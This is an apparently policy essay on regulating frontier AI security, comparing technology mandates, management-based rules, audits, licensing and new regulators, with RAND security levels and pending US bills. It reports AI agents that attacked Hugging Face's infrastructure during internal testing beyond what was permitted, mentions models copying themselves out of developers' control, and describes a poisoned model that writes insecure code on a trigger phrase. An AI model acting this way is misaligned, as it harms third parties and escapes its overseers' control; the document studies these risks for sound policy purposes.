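# Technology mandates, new regulators or audits: how to regulate AI security

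## What AI security rules protect and the forms they can take

AI security means protecting AI models, and the systems that train and run them, from theft, tampering and unauthorised action by people or by the models themselves. The question of how to regulate it mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments could specify the technical measures these companies must use, create a public body to write and enforce rules, require independent audits, or leave security to the companies. Several of these policies can be combined, although people often present them as alternatives.

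### What can go wrong

Most proposals aim to protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and a thief immediately gets what that money produced. Many of a model's safeguards, such as limits on what it will help with, are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version.

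The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares stolen weights to weights that a developer has deliberately published, except that the stolen model would on average be more capable and might have no mitigations, since thieves have no reputation or legal standing to protect. According to the report, there were no known, publicly confirmed cases of weight theft as of December 2025, though intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. This is only slightly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company might not know that its weights had been stolen.

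An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything, by altering the training data or the finished weights to change how the model behaves. For instance, the attacker could make the model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request, and customers would then build that code into their own systems. Some proposals therefore cover the training process as well as the weights. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies would first have to tell the government how they protect both, and stricter, more codified rules could follow as models grow more capable.

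In July 2026, a threat from inside one AI company reached another company. Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models were working as AI agents, acting through software tools instead of only answering questions, and had gone beyond what anyone had permitted. New calls for regulation followed (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*).

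### Why a company may protect too little

Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of regulation in general, makes a similar point about food companies, which will not stay in business very long if they make their customers ill. But it assumes that a firm's interests overlap only partly with the public's, and the same is true of model weights. A developer whose weights are stolen loses some of its lead over competitors, but it does not bear the losses from fraud or sabotage that others commit with the stolen copy, or its country's loss of advantage. The Hugging Face attack likewise hit a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. One expert in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) said that what happens inside frontier companies now affects everyone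 outside them.

The developer, however, bears the cost of prevention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closing the known gaps would take large investments in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and some of the work, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years. A company that bears all of the cost but gets only part of the benefit will invest too little in security. Competition makes this worse. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a race in which every company has an incentive to build faster than its rivals, so none can easily slow down alone. The paper is about safety, but the same pressure applies to security because it also takes time and money.

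Outsiders such as customers and investors also cannot tell a well-guarded developer from a careless one, so good security earns little reward. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That level should stop criminals but not a capable state. In December 2026, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection may well be fair, but nearly all outsiders lack that access. In this case, Anthropic had itself conceded in a risk report published in August that its security for its more capable models was not good enough.

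This argument gives a reason to expect companies to spend too little on security, though a company could in principle spend too much out of fear for its trade secrets. It doesn't show how large the shortfall is or what sort of rule, if any, would correct it.

### One aim written as five rules

The most useful classification of rules comes from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and several co-authors. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A technology mandate, also called a prescriptive rule, applies at the acting stage and names the measure the firm must use. A performance-based rule applies to the output, setting the required result but letting the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies to planning and requires the firm to assess its own risks, write a plan and, usually, follow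 it. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese 2019), a presentation of a National Academies study, adds the general duty, which obliges a firm to avoid the ultimate harm and penalises it if the harm occurs. Licensing requires a firm to get a public body's permission before acting.

Coglianese warns that people use "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently, and that some regulators call a rule performance-based when it concerns management. It is safer to look at what a rule requires the company to do than to rely on its label.

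One aim of AI security rules could be to prevent the theft of a frontier developer's model weights. This aim is narrow and leaves out distillation, in which a competitor sends a model many queries and trains another model on the answers, copying its capabilities without taking its weights. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this to American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Weight theft is still a clear enough case to use as an example.

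As a **technology mandate**, the rule might read: "The company shall encrypt stored weights, and shall let no one copy them without the approval of two authorised people." Such measures already exist. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists approval by several people among Anthropic's stated practices and refers developers to published US government security standards. An inspector would check whether the encryption is on and whether the log shows two approvals for every copy, and might try to make a copy with one approval to see if the system blocks it. These checks mostly have yes-or-no answers, so the rule is easy to follow and enforce. However, the inspector does not have to find out whether the weights are safe, so a company could comply fully and still have its weights stolen by thieves who can get around the approval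 requirement.

A **performance-based rule** would let the company choose how to protect its model weights. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) distinguishes loose from tight rules with a railway example. A loose rule requires that vegetation beside the track not become a fire hazard, while a tight one requires that it stay at least three feet away. For weights, the loose version would be "keep the weights secure against foreseeable attackers". A tight one might be "ten professional attackers, starting with an ordinary employee's laptop and given three months, must fail to copy the weights". The inspector would then examine who carried out the test attack, what the company allowed them to try, and how far they got.

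Performance-based rules are hard to apply to AI security because nobody can observe the result that matters. A regulator can measure a smokestack's emissions with a meter. For rare catastrophes, which include the theft of a frontier model, Coglianese and colleagues point out that someone has to predict performance instead of measuring it. Staged attacks can be used as a substitute for real ones, but a company may get good at stopping only the staged kind. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese argues that performance-based rules can work badly, and even create new problems, where regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

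A **management-based rule** might read: "The company shall identify the ways someone could steal its weights, write a plan to counter them, follow the plan, and revise it every year." Coglianese and Lazer think the case for this approach is strongest where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule, and where regulators cannot easily measure results. Their account of American meat plants illustrates what inspection would involve. Since 1996 each plant has had to list the hazards at each stage of processing, identify the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and keep records of what it measures and corrects. Government inspectors may read the plan and all the records, and may take their own samples. A plant needs no advance approval, but inspectors can later find it in violation if its plan is inadequate or if contaminated meat leaves the plant.

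An AI inspector would likewise check the list of threats for omissions, then compare the plan with the access logs. This takes far more judgement than testing a lock. It also requires a plan with definite commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise of controls that would make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", and scores it at zero for quantitative security thresholds. An inspector could not tell whether the company had kept that promise. The law's wording also matters. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which Coglianese and Lazer also describe, requires firms to write plans for reducing their use of the chemicals but does not require them to carry out those plans.

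A **general duty** is a rule that comes close to restating the aim, such as "The company shall not let anyone steal its weights." An inspector has little to check until a theft has happened and somebody has noticed it. The threat of a penalty may frighten companies into taking care, but the penalty comes after the weights have been stolen, and the rule gives no guidance to a firm that does not know how to protect them.

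**Licensing** makes a company wait for approval before it acts. A rule might read, "No company shall train a model above a set size until the authority has approved its protection of the weights." Clark and Hadfield treat licensing as related to prescriptive regulation, but they note that permission can depend on an inspection, a product test or a plan for managing risk. An inspector may therefore examine the same lock, staged attack or plan as under the other forms of regulation.

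Real laws mix these forms. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them against theft and unauthorised access. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the accompanying Code of Practice has providers set security goals in light of foreseeable threats. This is a management-based approach, but the Code also names encryption and access controls and calls for simulated attacks. It also covers the case in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. Coglianese reports similar mixing among pipeline and offshore regulators, who used every type of rule in all the cases the National Academies studied. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management-based rules for AI because its uses are so varied and change so quickly, but they accept that targeted prescriptive rules can sit alongside them where good practice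 is already clear.

### What the rule demands, who writes it and who checks

All five versions leave open who writes the rule and who checks that companies obey it. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), Coglianese divides any regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. He adds that the body that creates a rule usually enforces it too, but doesn't have to. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) similarly treats choosing an instrument and choosing how to enforce it as separate decisions.

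The requirement of two approvals could keep the same wording whether a legislature, an agency, a standards body or a company wrote it, and whether government inspectors, a private auditor or the company's own security team checked it. So "technology mandate" describes what a rule demands, while "new regulator" describes who writes it and perhaps who enforces it. Leaving security to the companies is also mainly a view about who writes the rule, and a company's rules for its own staff can be as rigid as a government's.

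An audit is an independent party's examination of whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. Requiring an audit determines only who checks, so it can be combined with either a technology mandate or a management-based rule. Under a technology mandate, the auditor tests the required technology. As an example of auditing under a management-based rule, Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Environmental Protection Agency experimented with using private auditors, including insurers' engineers, to check chemical plants against its risk management rules. The government required the plants to plan, the plants wrote their own plans, and the auditors checked compliance.

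An audit needs an adequate standard to check against. If a developer's only written policy lets any senior engineer copy the model weights to a laptop, an auditor who checks only against that policy can truthfully report full compliance. Someone has to supply a better standard, whether a legislature, an agency, or one of the competing private regulators that Clark and Hadfield would have companies hire under government supervision. Someone also has to attach consequences to bad findings, or the company can ignore them.

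### Hidden assumptions

A hidden assumption is a condition that a security measure or an audit finding depends on but that nobody has stated or tested. A finding may rest on one even when the standard is good and the check is competent. Suppose an auditor confirms that every copy of the weights recorded in the log has two approvals. This shows that no employee can steal the weights only if the two people who approve a copy are not working together and the administrators who maintain the lock and the log are honest. The hidden assumption is that everyone with access to the weights is trustworthy.

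When a company states what its safeguards don't cover, regulators can use that information even before anyone tests the safeguards. Anthropic's August risk report, as Faisal relays it, described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. Disclosing this weakness doesn't remove it, but it lets a regulator decide whether to accept it.

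## The case for prescribing specific security measures

When a regulator knows that a developer's safeguards don't protect against sophisticated insiders, supporters of technology mandates want it to require the specific missing measures, such as software that lets staff use a model's weights without being able to copy them. Such a rule is easy to follow and check. It is also hard to evade, because a company that hasn't built the required measure can't claim that its own approach is roughly equivalent.

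Prescribing specific measures also holds competitors to the same rules. Strict security slows research. If one developer cuts the number of people who can access its model weights from several hundred to twenty, its researchers will wait for approvals that a rival's researchers don't need. When the law sets the same limit for both, neither gains an advantage over the other, although a foreign rival not covered by the law still gains one.

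Probably the best argument for a list of compulsory measures is that it directly sets a minimum level of security for every company. Someone who wants to steal a frontier model usually doesn't need any particular developer's. If four companies have models of similar ability and three guard them well, the thief will try the fourth, and the public gets little benefit from the other three's efforts. Setting a minimum therefore matters more than raising the industry's average spending on security.

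Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, also argue that constraints make technology better. Their main example is zero trust architecture, a network design that checks the source of every request, even those from inside the network. They say government guidance and purchasing rules encouraged its use. But by their own account, cloud computing and remote work had already made the older design unworkable, so engineers had good reason to abandon it anyway. The example suggests that rules can help spread a good design, but it is weaker evidence that they lead engineers to develop one.

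### The measures RAND has listed

Anyone drafting a mandate for model weights would probably start from the five-level scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which reviewers reportedly applied to OpenAI and Anthropic. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, grades attackers by their resources, and estimates the minimum measures that would probably stop each grade of attacker. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

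| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Storage of weights only on servers, central management of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
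| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protected processors that keep weights encrypted during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Some of these measures exploit the size of a frontier model's weights, which can take up terabytes. If the hardware limits outbound data to one gigabyte an hour, a thief needs about six weeks to extract a single terabyte, which gives the company time to notice. Other measures are ordinary good practice, and RAND thinks the main danger at SL2 is that a company applies them unevenly and leaves blind spots.

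RAND's reason for listing specific measures resembles the argument for mandating them. Flexible security frameworks let each organisation define its own needs, so organisations reach very different conclusions about what good security requires. RAND considers this reasonable when a company risks mainly its own money, but not when a breach would affect society broadly. It also points out that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Excellent software won't stop an employee who takes a bribe. A compulsory list would make it harder for a company to work only on the parts it finds easy.

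Even so, RAND presents its benchmarks as recommendations. It calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says they should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. It warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its particular needs.

The experts' disagreements are another reason for caution. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3. At the top two levels they disagreed about the whole approach. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave, which some considered extremely useful and others considered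 ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Most experts would support a law requiring SL2, but it would mainly affect developers with weaker security. It would change little at OpenAI or Anthropic if their reported ratings, at or just below SL3, are roughly right. A mandate strong enough to stop state attackers would have to require expensive measures whose value experts dispute.

At SL5 the obstacle is technical as well. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach this level, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since made a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centres. An essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, by researchers who defined the original levels, proposes a national sprint to achieve SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), also from RAND,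 extends the scheme to the know-how behind models, which can leak in a brief conversation. It describes that framework, too, as "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

Legislators have so far borrowed the idea of an official list more than RAND's levels. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office announced in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), would direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to write an AI security playbook. The playbook would be guidance, though a later law could make it compulsory. The Stop Rogue AI Act of September 2026 goes further, but it covers AI agents rather than model weights. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST would write standards for finding, identifying and stopping agents on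 a network, and federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Other companies could treat the standards as advice.

### Counting the gaps in vague frameworks

Supporters of more specific rules can also cite *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), which examined three documents that organisations use to manage AI risks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each one line by line, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if someone followed it as written. Four industry experts then checked the findings, and the final list contained 136 concerns.

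The researchers gave each concern a likelihood from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4, and combined these into a risk score. From the scores they built four measures:

- The Risk Severity Index summarises how serious a document's concerns are overall.
- The Root Cause Vulnerability Score gives the share of total risk that comes from one cause. Processes with too little detail accounted for 0.33, or a third, of the risk in ALTAI.
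- The Attack Vector Potential Index measures exposure to particular kinds of attack. ALTAI did worst, at 0.51.
- The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage measures how much risk remains after an organisation complies. The researchers judged that NIST's framework left about 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and that the UK toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

They concluded that AI frameworks need more specific, prescriptive and enforceable requirements.

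The readers agreed closely, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. This shows that they applied the same idea of a security concern, but it doesn't show that organisations following these documents suffer more breaches. The study scored texts, and the researchers judged the likelihoods themselves. The scoring also handles rare disasters poorly. Multiplying likelihood by severity, as risk assessors usually do, gives a frequent but negligible problem a score of 5 and an unlikely catastrophe a score of 4.

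The study has a more basic weakness as an argument for mandates. Two of its four categories of root cause are "under-defined process" and "ambiguous specification", so a document that deliberately leaves the method to the user will tend to score badly however well its users do. The researchers also accept that none of the three documents was mainly intended to provide security controls. The study does show that complying with them gives a company little basis for calling itself secure.

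### Forcing companies to invent what they need

A mandate can also be technology-forcing, meaning that it requires something companies can't do yet. The usual example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars from model year 1975 to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons than the 1970 standards allowed. No car on sale at the time met these limits. Carmakers won a delay, but most new American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn these pollutants into less harmful gases. After more delays, the industry met the original limits for both pollutants by the early 1980s.

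The Act is a slightly odd example for supporters of technology mandates, because it was a performance-based rule. It limited tailpipe emissions and let the companies choose the device, without naming the catalytic converter. But lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, and no carmaker could have arranged a supply of unleaded petrol alone. The Environmental Protection Agency helped with a more specific rule, which required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974.

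AI security has a similar shortage of parts. RAND recommends developing hardware modules that would hold a model's weights and let the model answer requests without the weights leaving the module. A single developer might not pay for the research, and a chipmaker might doubt that anyone would buy the result. A law requiring such modules within five years would promise the chipmaker a market, and to that extent the analogy with the converter works well.

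The comparison with catalytic converters works less well once the device exists, because attackers look for ways around security measures. A converter that removes 90% of a pollutant in a fair test will do about as well on the road until it wears out. But a security module that defeats every attack its testers try may fail against a technique that someone finds the following year. IFP's paper also predicts that AI models will strengthen hackers with few resources, so a measure that RAND matched to one grade of attacker in 2024 may no longer stop that grade. The measures would then need more work after the deadline.

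In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and clean their exhaust properly only during it. AI security rules have to deal with similar evasion by regulated companies, as well as with thieves. A technology-forcing rule for AI would therefore need repeated attacks on the finished device by testers the company doesn't choose, and a way to revise the requirement when those attacks succeed.

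### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would write a technical measure into American law to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. It would protect the hardware that runs models, not the models themselves. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a server company's co-founder for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In December, negotiators included it in the text of the annual defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that this text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and still needed final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds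 AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

The best-known mechanism in the bill is a "ping", in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by getting another device to answer in its name. The check is unusually strong for a security measure because it rests on physics, but it also depends on the chip's key staying secret.

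The bill also allows alternatives to pings. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the customer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes similar options from the version that the committee passed in March. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections at regular intervals give smugglers time to move things beforehand. The objection seems right, and it shows that the options can differ greatly in strength.

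That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". This is nearly the opposite of the Clean Air Act's approach. Companies would not have to invent anything new, but the first requirement would be limited to what was possible when the law passed.

Whether pings are feasible has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did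 not respond to questions about his account. Anyone writing a technology mandate faces this problem, because the companies that know most about what is possible may also want to avoid the cost.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location checks could make chips less secure. Critics raise the same worry about the wiretap access that telephone companies have to build. Supporters think the checks would allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, says that without the checks officials must choose between broad export limits, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and freer exports, which make smuggling easier.

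### Banning default passwords

The UK's ban on default passwords is simpler and already law. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations, in force since 29 April 2024, the password on an internet-connected consumer device must be unique to that device or set by the user. Unique passwords may not simply count upwards from one device to the next. Manufacturers must also publish a way to report security flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules, and the maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

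The UK's ban on shared default passwords has most of the virtues that supporters claim for mandates. An inspector can check compliance by buying two cameras of the same model and comparing their passwords. Every manufacturer selling in the UK bears a similar small cost, and those with the worst habits have to change most. The rule also addresses a well-understood attack. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about sixty common factory logins. Attackers can still look for flaws in a device's software, but shared factory passwords won't work on devices that comply.

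The lesson for AI is fairly narrow. A ban works well against a practice that is easy to give up and almost never worth keeping. Some practices at AI companies may fit this description, such as keeping copies of weights on laptops or sharing an administrator's account. Limits on how many researchers can access the weights are different, because they are very burdensome and their benefits are uncertain.

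### A security bill with a different target

Despite its name, the American AI Security Act mainly concerns what models can do. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on 18 September 2026, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Developers of the most powerful models would have to give the NSA full access before release, so that it could evaluate whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills describes no requirement for specific protective measures, such as encrypting model weights or limiting access to them. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

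The bill departs from President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing. The *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* argues that good companies will cooperate without being compelled but others may not, which is again the argument for a minimum standard.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July, comes closer to a technology mandate. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). An inspector could ask to see this capability in use, and developers could choose how to build it.

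### When measures age, or everyone shares one flaw

Critics object that security measures become outdated faster than laws change. Rules that made staff change their passwords every few months stayed in place after experts had come to oppose them. RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly, and in 2024 it said the protected processors it recommends for SL4 were not yet ready for production use. Expiry dates are a reasonable answer. A measure could lapse after three years unless the regulator showed that it still worked. But a busy regulator may let a useful measure lapse, or renew a useless one without looking closely. Setting different expiry dates for different measures would help, because the rule against shared administrator accounts will probably still make sense in ten years and a rule about a particular processor may not.

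Companies also differ, so a measure that suits a developer that keeps its weights in its own data centre may be impossible for one that rents computers from a cloud provider. Short deadlines can make compliance harder still. On 12 June 2026, Mills reports, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to two of its models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

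Supporters reply that the law can keep its compulsory list short and let a company use an equivalent measure if it proves the protection is as good. The UK password rules do something like this by accepting specified parts of recognised international standards. US regulators went further in 2022 by replacing many fixed requirements for pipelines with security outcomes. But somebody has to decide what counts as equivalent, and each exception brings back some of the judgement and argument that the mandate was supposed to avoid. Substitutes are therefore best allowed only for measures that some companies can't use.

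The most serious objection is that a uniform defence can fail everywhere at once. If the law makes every developer buy the same kind of vault for its weights, a flaw in that vault exposes all of them, and a state has more reason to spend years looking for it. According to RAND, well-funded attackers already seek out flaws in widely used software because they can reuse them. One example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public in 2014 and left many systems open to attack long after a fix was available.

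No law had made all those organisations choose OpenSSL, so leaving the choice to companies doesn't guarantee variety. A careful mandate could reduce the danger by requiring encryption without naming a product, and by requiring separate layers of defence, as RAND does from SL3 upwards. But the layers have to be independent, which is much harder to inspect than a password. Two products from different suppliers may contain the same open-source code without the developer or the inspector knowing.

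## The case for a new regulatory body, and for relying on existing ones

Checking whether two security products contain the same open-source code requires technical skill and the right to examine both. Supporters of a dedicated AI regulator want to gather people with that skill in one office that would both write and enforce rules.

Few people can attack a developer's network as a foreign intelligence service would, and AI companies pay them well. A single office with thirty of them could test every frontier developer in turn, but if the health, energy and financial regulators hired two each, none of the three could run a serious test attack.

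A government office can also act on classified information. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state has found a way into a type of server that two developers use. A regulator whose staff hold security clearances could order both companies to replace the servers, and check that they had, without publishing the reason. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) makes a similar argument for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, on the grounds that governments have expertise and sensitive data that are especially valuable for such testing.

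A regulator can update an outdated list of security measures without waiting for a new law. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year, but a legislature may not return to the subject for a decade.

Supporters also want a regulator that can stop a dangerous release, because fines come only after the harm. But a regulator with power only over releases would act too late to prevent security failures during development. A thief can copy the weights while the company is still training or testing the model, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

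### Registers and licences

A regulator's role could range from as little as keeping a register, so that the government knows which companies are training frontier models, to issuing licences. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) examined registration and licensing, along with disclosure and auditing. They warn that a proposal may be a poor match for the harm it is meant to prevent, or may require work that no agency has the staff or agreed measurements to do. They also worry that licensing would protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays, from new competitors.

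A register passes this test fairly easily because it is meant to do so little. It gives the regulator a list of premises to visit and somebody to call when an intelligence agency spots a threat, but it doesn't make any model weights safer by itself.

A licence could do that, but the licensing authority needs a standard for granting one. RAND's experts agreed about basic security but not about how to stop states, so an authority could refuse a careless company with some confidence, but it would be guessing whether a careful company it approved could withstand an attack by a state.

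The authority could learn from incident reports. Daniel Ho, one of Guha's co-authors, has urged lawmakers to combine checks before release with reports of what goes wrong afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If one developer had to report a failed attempt to copy its weights, the regulator could look for the same weakness at the others.

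### Who would run it and who would pay

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the AI industry would mostly fund. His model is FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and federal law requires nearly all of them to belong. FINRA examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

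The AI version would have independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Any model that reached set scores on its tests would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months, and it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

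This design deals well with scarce expertise, since industry funding could pay for salaries that match those at AI companies. It is weaker on security because the compulsory tests would cover what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, while developers would only "be encouraged" to adopt strong internal cybersecurity and vet key staff. A company could pass every test while keeping its model weights on a badly guarded server. The comparison with FINRA also depends on having a capable government agency to oversee the private body, and AI has no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

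*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, relies on the state instead. The standards institute NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would work like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

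Federal examiners would then work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, as they already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. This is a large improvement on a review before release. If a team gave two hundred contractors access to the weights for two weeks, a resident examiner might notice on the first day, while a yearly inspection could easily miss it.

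The proposal's penalties mainly concern AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, so it is unclear what an examiner could do about a company that guarded a civilian model badly. The proposal also doesn't say which agency would employ the examiners or who would pay them.

Proposals differ on where in government a regulator belongs. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in September 2026 with a bill that would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department approve models. That department has some of the world's most powerful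 supercomputers and long experience of national security research, so it could start with more of the necessary skills than a new commission. In September the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, is the most detailed of the American proposals. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would have to register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The plan would have to cover the cybersecurity of model weights,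 and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for it. Those requirements are probably the most important part of the bill for AI security, because they could be as weak as a promise to take care or as strict as something like RAND's third level. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, would have to report any unauthorised access to weights.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The power therefore extends to the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened. The procedure has several steps:

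- The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. This order expires after 45 days.
- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
- The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.
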